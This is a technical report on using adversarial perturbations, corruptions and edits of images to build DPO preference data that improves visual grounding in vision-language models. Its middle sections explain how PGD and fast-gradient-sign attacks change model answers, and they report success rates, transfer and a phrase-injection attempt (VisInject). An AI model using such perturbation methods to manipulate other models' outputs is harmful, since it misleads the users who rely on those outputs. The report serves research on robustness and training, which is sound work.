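# Image perturbations as a source of preference data for visual grounding in multimodal models

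## Vision-language models, visual grounding and training on preferences

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, so it can answer a user's question about a photograph. Papers also call these systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Their answers sometimes contradict the photograph, and a change to the photograph too small for a person to notice can be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Several research groups now use this weakness to create training data. They alter images, by tiny optimised changes or by cruder means such as noise and cropping, to obtain pairs of better and worse examples, and then train the model to prefer the better one. They hope the model will then base its answers more on what the image shows. Whether it does depends on how these models process images and on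 what preference training does and does not require of them.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, called its embedding. To generate text, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. To accept images, it needs something that turns pixels into vectors of the same kind. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two.

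The encoder usually cuts the image into a grid of square patches and converts each patch into a vector. A transformer, the same type of network as the language model, then updates each patch's vector using all the others. The connector converts the results into vectors of the size that the language model takes as input.

The connector can be very simple. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, it is a single trainable matrix that maps image features into the space of word embeddings. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer neural network and switched to a version of the CLIP encoder that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, is still a standard test subject in research on preference training. Its encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels on a side, which form a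 24 × 24 grid, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the count as 576 tokens. The language model receives these tokens as vectors in the same sequence as the words of the question.

Newer models compress image features more. Google's Gemma 3 splits an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. It also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In all these designs, next-token probabilities are differentiable with respect to the image's pixels, so an attacker can use optimisation to find an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the image that alters the output.

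*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) outlines how these models are trained. Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the whole model on instructions about images. The language model has therefore learned a great deal about what the world usually looks like before it receives any visual input.

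### Visual grounding and the language prior

In this report, an answer is visually grounded to the extent that it relies on what the image shows. In computer vision, "grounding" can also mean taking a phrase such as "the cup on the left" and locating the object it describes with a bounding box. Vo uses this second sense when grouping grounding with referring expressions.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give reliance a formula. Take a question Q with its image V, and draw a second image V′ independently from the images that could accompany the same question. Then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers in the two cases, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Grounding is the average of that comparison:

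G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

G is zero exactly when the answer probabilities are the same for every image. A positive G shows only that the image affects these probabilities. A useless model that answered "yes" to every bright photograph and "no" to every dark one would still have a high G.

When grounding is low, a model falls back on its language prior, the answer it would give from the question and its general knowledge without the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and asked models to count the stripes. The models tended to answer three. That answer is fluent and true of nearly every Adidas shoe, so the error is apparent only from the picture. Across seven kinds of altered or unusual image, five leading models of early 2025 counted correctly 17.05% of the time on average, although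 they scored 100% on unaltered versions of the familiar subjects. About three quarters of their answers were the ones common knowledge would suggest.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains wide. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each image for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the normal count, which is hard to explain as bad counting. Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore poor evidence of grounding, because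 a model can answer correctly from its prior alone.

The term "language prior" can be misleading, because the image may trigger the prior even when the question's wording doesn't. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy barely changed. The models most likely recognised the parrot in the picture and then recalled how many legs parrots have. Consistent with this, blurring everything except the feature to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The image therefore affects such an answer, and G is above zero, but the answer still comes from the prior. It depends on what kind of thing the image shows and hardly at all on the detail that the question is about.

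A cruder check is to remove the image and compare the answers, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does to detect reliance on text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four frontier models from 2025 on six widely used benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, partly because the benchmark questions often give the answer away. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on the held-out test.

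Training data have the same weakness. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it differ in average loss by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the training questions of the form "Is the grass green?" have the answer yes. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20 on these questions, while one that reads the colour off every picture without error has a loss of zero. Using the picture can therefore lower the loss by only about 0.20, and by even less on more predictable questions.

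### Direct preference optimization

Ordinary fine-tuning uses one good answer per question, while preference training uses a chosen answer and a rejected one, and teaches the model to favour the chosen one. Most work with perturbed images builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. One step in the derivation of DPO fails when the two members of a pair have different images.

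DPO starts from an assumption about how preferences arise. Each answer y to an input x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the answer is. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer y_c to the rejected answer y_r:

P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5.

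Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the reward. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the model's answers, while a penalty with weight β kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model π_ref. The best model under that penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, scale it up or down according to the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

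r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute, since it only takes running both models on the same answer. Z(x) is hopeless, because it is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) depends on the input alone. If both answers respond to the same input, the two copies of β log Z(x) are equal and subtract to zero. What remains is the DPO loss:

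L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

For a vision-language model, the input x is an image together with a question, so Z cancels only if both the image and the question are the same. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that Z does not cancel for image pairs, which compare one answer on two images. Z then takes two different values, so a method that drops it anyway no longer follows the derivation.

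At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose the log-ratio later reaches +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. So even large shifts in probability reduce the loss only modestly. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, while a smaller one lets it drift further and risks overfitting, as Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) note in *DA-DPO*.

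Each update is also weighted by β times σ of the negative margin. The σ term is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the example, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for less.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, although the chosen answer would be less probable than before training. This problem occurs in practice. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed in *mDPO* that DPO on vision-language models often lowers the probability of the chosen answer.

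### Preferences that need no image

In a multimodal preference pair, the chosen answer is supposed to be better because of what the image shows, but the loss does not require the model to use the image. For example, a photograph might show a plate and a fork on a table. The chosen answer mentions the plate and the fork, and the rejected one adds a knife. Training can lower the loss on this pair by making the model's mention of a knife depend on whether the image contains one, or by making the model less likely to mention knives regardless of the image.

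Such a text-only rule might work rather well over a whole dataset, because invented objects are predictable. Li and colleagues found that around half of the objects that four early models invented were among the ten most common in the image collection. The rule would stop working only if the same two answers also appeared with their roles reversed, for a photograph of a table that does have a knife on it.

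Wang and colleagues named the problem "unconditional preference". To demonstrate it, they trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the images removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, which measures how much invented content answers contain. If anything, the version trained without images did slightly better.

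This result is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. MMHal-Bench has only 96 images, and DPO with images had raised the score from 2.11 to just 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, so there was little gain to lose when the images were removed. Still, the experiment makes it hard to take a better score after DPO as evidence that the model learned from the images in its preference data. The score also does not measure how much the trained model relies on an image when it answers.

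Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the DPO objective. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, they measure how much the margin between the chosen and rejected answers changes when helpful context is added to the input. Under standard DPO and two of its variants, the changes cluster near zero, so the extra context hardly strengthens the preference. Models with larger changes also invented fewer objects. They attribute this weak response to context to DPO computing its margin on one fixed input, so the loss doesn't reward a margin that grows as the evidence improves. They added a term that rewards this growth and another that keeps the ranking correct when the context is missing. Compared with DPO on the same captioned data, these changes to the loss lowered the share of responses with invented objects on Object HalBench from 5.9% to 4.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 2.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B.

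In their main experiments, however, the context is a caption and the image is always present. A model that had already extracted everything useful from the image would also gain nothing from a caption, so a difference near zero is ambiguous on its own. Together with the deleted-image experiment, it is good evidence that DPO alone does not lead a model to use everything in its input. It is still unclear how much of the image a DPO-trained model ignores. One natural remedy is to build preference pairs that differ only in the image, so that no text-based rule can separate them.

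### The benchmarks

Most experiments on these methods report results on the same few tests.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The usual version has 500 images with six questions each, according to *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), and half of the questions are about absent objects. These objects are either chosen at random, common in the dataset, or often found with the objects in the picture. The third set is called "adversarial", but the name is unrelated to adversarial perturbations, and POPE's images are ordinary photographs.

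Object HalBench tests how often a model invents objects when it describes images freely. It has 300 instances with varied prompts, and a metric named CHAIR counts the objects that a description mentions but that are not in the image. The object-level score is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and the response-level score is the share of responses that contain at least one invented object. Lower is better on both. CHAIR is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the length of the description. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about 40% and the response-level score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

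AMBER has a generative part, which also tests image description, with about 1,000 images. It measures a variant of CHAIR as well as coverage, which is how many of the objects in the image the description mentions. Coverage helps identify a model that avoids errors by writing very little. The discriminative part has questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, scored by accuracy and F1 (a balance of precision and recall).

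MMHal-Bench contains eight types of open-ended questions about 96 images. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human annotation, scores it from 0 to 6, and judges whether it contains a hallucination.

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) specifically tests how much a model relies on its language prior. One of its images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. To pass the final test, a model must accept the statement that the statue holds a sword and reject the statement that it holds a torch. A model could fail for reasons other than the prior, so it first has to pass three easier tests. It must correctly answer that the real statue holds a torch, recognise the statue in the altered image, and accept that the statue holds a sword when a text description says so. A model that passes all three but fails the final test has very likely relied on its prior. Lee and colleagues found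 that every model they tested except GPT-4o relied heavily on the prior, though models with preference training against hallucination tended to do so less.

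## How a small change to an image changes the answer

A researcher building preference pairs from altered images first needs an alteration that changes the model's answer. Random noise sometimes works, but optimisation is far more reliable and works with changes too small to see, because it can use the model's gradients to choose whether to raise or lower each colour value in the image.

### The search for a harmful change

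Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search as a constrained problem. Take an image x and its correct answer y, and let L be a loss that rises as the model makes y less likely. The aim is to find the change δ that raises the loss most while staying within a size limit:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

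Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed. The maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets every red, green and blue value change by up to 4. A value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 96 to 104. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) also lists other norms, such as one that limits how many values change rather than how far each one moves.

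This version of the problem is untargeted because any answer other than y counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the researcher picks a specific wrong answer and minimises the loss on that answer instead.

The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training uses gradients to work out how to adjust the parameters. The same procedure can compute the gradient with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The method discards the size of each gradient entry, keeps its sign, and moves every value by the full budget:

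x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change how GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labelled a photograph.

A gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

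xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

The projection Π keeps each change within the budget. If the budget is four and a step takes a pixel value from 100 to 106, Π brings it back to 104. Researchers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the whole search several times. A single step from the original image with α = ε is the same as the fast gradient sign method.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the conjecture is more of a working assumption for a vision-language model that writes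 whole sentences.

### Why invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the colour values. Suppose the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". To lower it as much as possible, the attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight by ε and raises each value that has a negative weight by ε. All these changes lower the score, by a total of ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the mean absolute weight.

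An image at the resolution LLaVA-1.5 uses has 336 × 336 pixels with three colours each, which makes 338,688 values. Put the values on a scale from 0 to 1, take ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, and let the mean absolute weight be 0.001:

0.0157 × 0.001 × 338,688 ≈ 5.3

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.000016 to the change in the log-odds of "yes", and no pixel visibly changes. Yet a total shift of 5.3 lowers a model's confidence in "yes" from 95% to about 9%.

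Random noise of the same size barely changes this model's output. When each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel. With equal weights, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.009, which is nearly 600 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a digit classifier on altered images. The classifier originally misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training on such images cut the error to 17.9%, whereas training on images with random noise within the same size limit left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

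Real networks are not weighted sums, so the linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption that a network is roughly linear around each image. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it doesn't establish that a real network fails in this way.

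### What to optimise, and where

The constrained problem can maximise a quantity other than the loss on the correct answer, and it can change something other than pixels. Three methods for preference training differ in these choices.

The most direct option is to perturb the image so that the correct answer becomes less likely. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, introduces MBPO, which does this with 20 steps of PGD on the pixels. This requires a correct answer for every image, and gradients that run back through the language model, the connector and the encoder. Liu, Xiong and colleagues expect the model to fall back on its language prior once the perturbation has suppressed the relevant visual information. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because a perturbation can also lower the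 probability of the correct answer by making the model mistake a fork for a spoon.

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to resist attack, also alters pixels, but it maximises the squared distance between the encoder's features for the altered image and for the original. Finding the perturbation needs no question, answer or language model. Leaving out the language model saves a lot of computation, since the encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in four recent models, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026).

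The drawback of attacking the encoder is that its features may change in ways that matter little to the language model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the fifth of image patches most important to a CLIP encoder with the fifth most important to LLaVA when it generates text. The shared patches, divided by all patches in either set, gave an overlap of 0.112, compared with about 0.11 for two fifths picked at random. Attention maps are a rough guide to what a model uses, but an overlap no better than chance is a good reason to check that an encoder attack has changed the answer.

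In *B-APO*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) alter the connector's output rather than the image's pixels, so that the encoder can't weaken the change before it reaches the language model. Their attack moves the answer probabilities closer to those the model gives when the image is masked.

| Method | What changes | What the attack seeks | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | Pixels | A lower probability for the correct answer | The correct answer and the full model |
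| AdPO | Pixels | Encoder features far from the original ones | The encoder only |
| B-APO | Connector output | Answer probabilities close to those without an image | The language model and a run with the image masked, but no correct answer |

A change to the connector's output may give the language model vectors that no image could produce, not even an unrealistic one. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the connector produces 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 2.4 million numbers in total, all computed from 338,688 colour values. The outputs that images can produce therefore form a thin surface in a much larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a step in an arbitrary direction almost always leaves that surface.

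B-APO raises its budget from 0.01 to 0.05 during training, but these numbers are hard to interpret because they are in the units of the connector's output. A budget of 0.05 there has no fixed relation to a pixel budget of 0.05, and no one can check by eye whether the change is imperceptible. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, activations grew very large in networks where they were unbounded, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. The same could happen to a method that trains the connector as well as the language model. The altered vectors may still be close to those of a real image, and training on them could then help with real images too, but the attack does not ensure this.

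### How exposed current models are

Attacking the encoder alone is enough to disrupt small open models. Zini and colleagues attacked the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, using 1,000 photographs and 50 gradient steps per image. Another language model judged whether each model's description of the altered image still matched its description of the original. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack succeeded on 93.0% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. Some of these successes may be ordinary variation, since two fair descriptions of the same photograph can differ. The budget is also about three times the 4/255 used in the worked example.

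Steering a model towards a particular answer is much harder than just changing its answer. When Zini and colleagues tried to make each image pass for another chosen at random, success at the same budget ranged from 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% for Granite-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised Qwen2.5-VL from 9.2% to 25.0% but left Phi-3.5-Vision below 2%. Liu and Lao (2026) found an even wider gap in *VisInject*, though they tested only seven photographs. Their perturbations, meant to work for any question, changed 66.4% of answers but produced some trace of the intended phrase in only 0.756%.

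For anyone making preference data, this means that wrong answers are easy to produce but hard to control. An untargeted attack readily makes a model stop describing a fork, but it doesn't control whether the model then names a knife, as its language prior might suggest, or something unrelated to the table. Results from random image pairs probably overstate the difficulty of getting a particular wrong answer, though, because an answer that the model already favours from the text should be easier to produce than a description of an unrelated photograph.

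Perturbations computed on one model can also change the answers of another. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, computed them on public models such as CLIP and BLIP and used them to steer the answers of other models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between models with different encoders. They improved transfer by concentrating the perturbation on the regions that match a caption of the image. An image perturbed to mislead one model may therefore not mislead another, which limits how far researchers can reuse such images as training data.

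### Features or bugs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the invisible patterns a model responds to often carry real information about what an image shows, so responding to them need not be a malfunction.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary images but can mislead the classifier under attack. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both lower the loss.

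Ilyas and colleagues took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set seemed mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set got 63.3% of unaltered test images right when the new labels were random. It still got 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, even though learning from the visible content would then lead to wrong answers on the test. Guessing would get 10%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in unaltered images too.

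Some perturbations work differently. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fooled one classifier but not similar ones. They succeeded against the original classifier 98.6% of the time. Against a newly trained copy, they succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. A classifier trained on the relabelled images scored 2.5% on the normal test. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

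Other critics question how real non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that images containing only these features work well for training a classifier with labels but poorly for three methods that learn without labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, these images gave 31% of the accuracy of normal images, compared with 79% for robust features. This is a reason for caution with vision-language models, since encoders such as CLIP learn from captions rather than a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes the middle position that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

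Much of the dispute seems to depend on the perturbation budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether perturbations made for one CIFAR-10 classifier also changed the output of four others that differed only in their random starting point. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful perturbations had hardly any effect on the other classifiers, which suggests that they exploited a quirk of the first. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

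These results all come from small classifiers, but they are relevant to how perturbations affect vision-language models. If a perturbation adds features of a knife to an image, a model that then reports a knife is responding to the pixels, and its language prior needn't be involved. MBPO's rationale requires the perturbation to remove evidence instead. Neither the classifier experiments nor a wrong answer alone can show whether the perturbation adds features or removes evidence in a vision-language model's input.

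### Perturbations, corruptions and content edits

Preference training methods also alter images without optimisation, and the kind of alteration determines what a changed answer means. For example, a model could be asked what is on the table in the earlier photograph of a plate and a fork.

An optimiser fits an adversarial perturbation to the model. The perturbed photograph looks the same to a person, so "a plate and a fork" is still correct, and a model that now answers differently has made a mistake.

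Corruptions such as noise, blur, cropping and masking are not tailored to the model, and the right answer depends on how severe they are. In an image of a plate and a fork, light noise leaves the fork recognisable. Under heavy blur, the best answer may be that there is a plate and an object that can't be identified. A crop can remove the fork, which makes "a plate" a correct description of what is left.

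A content edit alters what the image shows. If someone replaces the fork with a knife, the right answer changes, and a model that repeats its old answer is wrong. The fourth stripe on the Adidas shoe and the rabbit with four ears are also content edits.

A changed answer is an error after an adversarial perturbation and the desired response after an edit to the relevant object, but it could be either after a corruption.

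Corruptions are easy to produce because they need neither gradients nor a correct answer, but they may miss the evidence that matters. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues masked random patches, captions lost only a moderate share of their keywords. Captions lost considerably more when the same number of patches were masked but were chosen because they matched the caption. Liu, Xiong and colleagues make a related case for optimisation, arguing that answers to randomly distorted images may not be clearly wrong and so may make poor rejected examples. At the other extreme, *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the information in one of the model's inputs to obtain biased answers. Zhao, Ding and colleagues describe this as masking the input completely, and object that real images are seldom missing altogether.

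The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. At the largest budget that Zini and colleagues tested, 0.20, each colour value can change by up to 51 out of 255, enough in principle to obscure a faint object or draw a new one. Even an optimiser's alteration might then change the right answer. Whether the right answer changes also depends on the question. Cutting the fork out of the photograph changes the right answer to "What is on the table?" but not to "What colour is the plate?"

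## Turning a changed answer into a preference pair

When altering an image changes a model's answer, a researcher has two images and two answers. DPO compares two items, each with one image and one answer, and there are four useful ways to pick them. Depending on the choice, the same changed answer can train a model to rely on what an image shows or to disregard it.

### Four pairs from one photograph

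The earlier example pairs a photograph of a plate and a fork with the question "What is on the table?" The model correctly answers "a plate and a fork" for the original image V, but incorrectly answers "a plate and a knife" for an altered copy V′. We call these answers "fork" and "knife" for short.

A response pair compares the two answers, "fork" and "knife", on the original image. An image pair compares "fork" on the two images, with the original image chosen. A cross-image pair compares "fork" on the original image with "knife" on the altered one. A stability pair compares the two answers on the altered image, with "fork" chosen.

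| Pair | Training raises | Training lowers | Sound only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response pair | "fork" on the original | "knife" on the original | "knife" is wrong for the original |
| Image pair | "fork" on the original | "fork" on the altered image | the alteration removed the evidence for the fork |
| Cross-image pair | "fork" on the original | "knife" on the altered image | "knife" is wrong for the altered image |
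| Stability pair | "fork" on the altered image | "knife" on the altered image | the alteration left the evidence for the fork in place |

"Raises" and "lowers" are relative, since both answers' probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further. All four pairs also assume that "fork" is the correct answer for the original image.

In a response pair, the altered image is used only to generate a plausible wrong answer, not in training. An image pair doesn't need the wrong answer. The response pair and the stability pair each keep the image and question fixed, so the Z terms cancel as in ordinary DPO. The other two pairs compare different inputs, so their Z terms don't fully cancel.

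A little algebra shows how the pairs relate. Let s(y, V) be the log-ratio for answer y on image V, which measures how far training has moved that answer's probability from the reference model's. The margin of the cross-image pair is then the sum of two other margins:

s(fork, V) − s(knife, V′) = [ s(fork, V) − s(fork, V′) ] + [ s(fork, V′) − s(knife, V′) ]

The first bracket is the margin of the image pair and the second is that of the stability pair. Because s(fork, V′) has opposite signs in the two, an image pair and a stability pair built from the same alteration push the probability of "fork" on V′ in opposite directions, and at most one of them can be right. The cross-image pair avoids this conflict because its margin omits s(fork, V′), but it never compares the two answers on the same image. Suppose that training moves "fork" on V by +1, "knife" on V by +3 and "knife" on V′ by −4. The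 cross-image margin rises by 5, even though the model has moved towards the wrong answer on the original photograph. This case is extreme, since what a model learns about V′ will usually carry over to a similar image, but the loss does not rule it out.

### What the alteration must have done

Suppose that V′ differs from V by an invisible adversarial perturbation, so "a plate and a fork" is still the right answer, but the model's probability for it falls from 0.80 on V to 0.30 on V′. Training on an image pair would make this error worse by pushing the 0.30 down further, even though V′ still shows the evidence for the answer. Because the perturbation is the only difference between the images, the model can widen the gap between the two probabilities only by responding more strongly to the perturbation. A stability pair would push the 0.30 up instead.

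Training a model to lower the probability of "fork" on the perturbed image teaches it to abandon a right answer when its input is slightly disturbed. This could be defended on the grounds that the encoder's features may no longer indicate a fork, which would leave the language model without evidence for one. But those features still came from a photograph with a fork in it, so "fork" remains the right answer.

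Stability pairs go wrong in the opposite case, when the perturbation removes something the answer describes. A crop that cuts the fork out of the photograph works well for an image pair, but training on it as a stability pair raises the probability of "a plate and a fork" even though V′ no longer shows a fork. The model can then improve only by guessing that a table with a plate on it probably has a fork too. That strengthens the language prior, which most of these methods aim to weaken.

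It would be a mistake in an image pair about the plate's colour, though, because the colour is still visible. After heavy blur, neither an image pair nor a stability pair fits well, because it is unclear whether the fork can still be seen.

Response pairs work with a much wider range of alterations than cross-image pairs, because both answers are judged only against the original image. It doesn't matter whether the alteration hid the fork, blurred it or left it untouched. It can even replace the fork with a knife. If the model then answers "knife", it is right about the edited image but wrong about the original, so "knife" makes a good rejected answer for the original. In a cross-image pair, the same edit would train the model to give "knife" a lower probability on a picture of a knife.

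This tolerance is probably one reason why response pairs are common among methods that use crude corruptions. The drawback is that both answers share one image, so a text-only rule can separate them.

### Deciding which answer is better

The example assumed that someone knows which answer is right. People can judge this, but Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, put the cost of 10,000 human-evaluated examples at $3,000. Their method, SeVa, needs no judge. The model answers each question once on the original image and once on an altered copy. Zhu and colleagues assume that the answer from the original image is better. They discard pairs with identical answers, which cut 16,000 question-image combinations to about 8,000, and train on the rest with DPO. The check compares text rather than meaning, so "a plate and a fork" and "a fork and a plate" count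 as different, and the model is then trained to prefer one right answer to another.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *VisualDeltas*. They shrank each image to a tenth of its width and height, leaving 1% of the pixels, and built two kinds of training set. For the unlabelled variant, they treated every answer on the full-size image as better than the answer on the small one. For the labelled variant, they checked the answers against the ground truth and kept a pair only if the model was right on the full-size image and wrong on the small one.

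HiTab, a set of questions about tables shown as images, indicates how often the unlabelled variant gets the ranking right. For 1,584 questions, the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell into four groups:

| Full-size image | Shrunken image | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 38.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.6% |
| Right | Right | 28.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 28.3% |

In 607 of the 680 cases (89%) where only one of the two answers was right, the right answer came from the full-size image. But on 57% of the questions, the two answers were equally right or equally wrong. The unlabelled variant still ranks them, so most of its pairs contain no information about correctness.

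For the 73 questions in the second row, the "bad" image led to the better answer. Huang and colleagues attribute these corrections to lucky guesses or noise. A model that picks its tokens at random can give two different answers to the same question about the same image, and these random changes can make the answer better or worse. Some of the 607 errors must therefore be due to chance too. Some of the 73 corrections may instead be real effects of the alteration, since losing part of an image sometimes helps, as it did with the blurred images in *CounterCount*.

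The assumption is much weaker for mild alterations. Shrinking the tables to 80% or 60% of their size raised the number of right answers from 1,063 to 1,077. The difference could be chance, but at least as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Where correctness changed, labelling the full-size answer as better would therefore have been wrong at least as often as right. Accuracy fell sharply only below 40% of the original size, to 56.5% at a fifth and 33.4% at a tenth.

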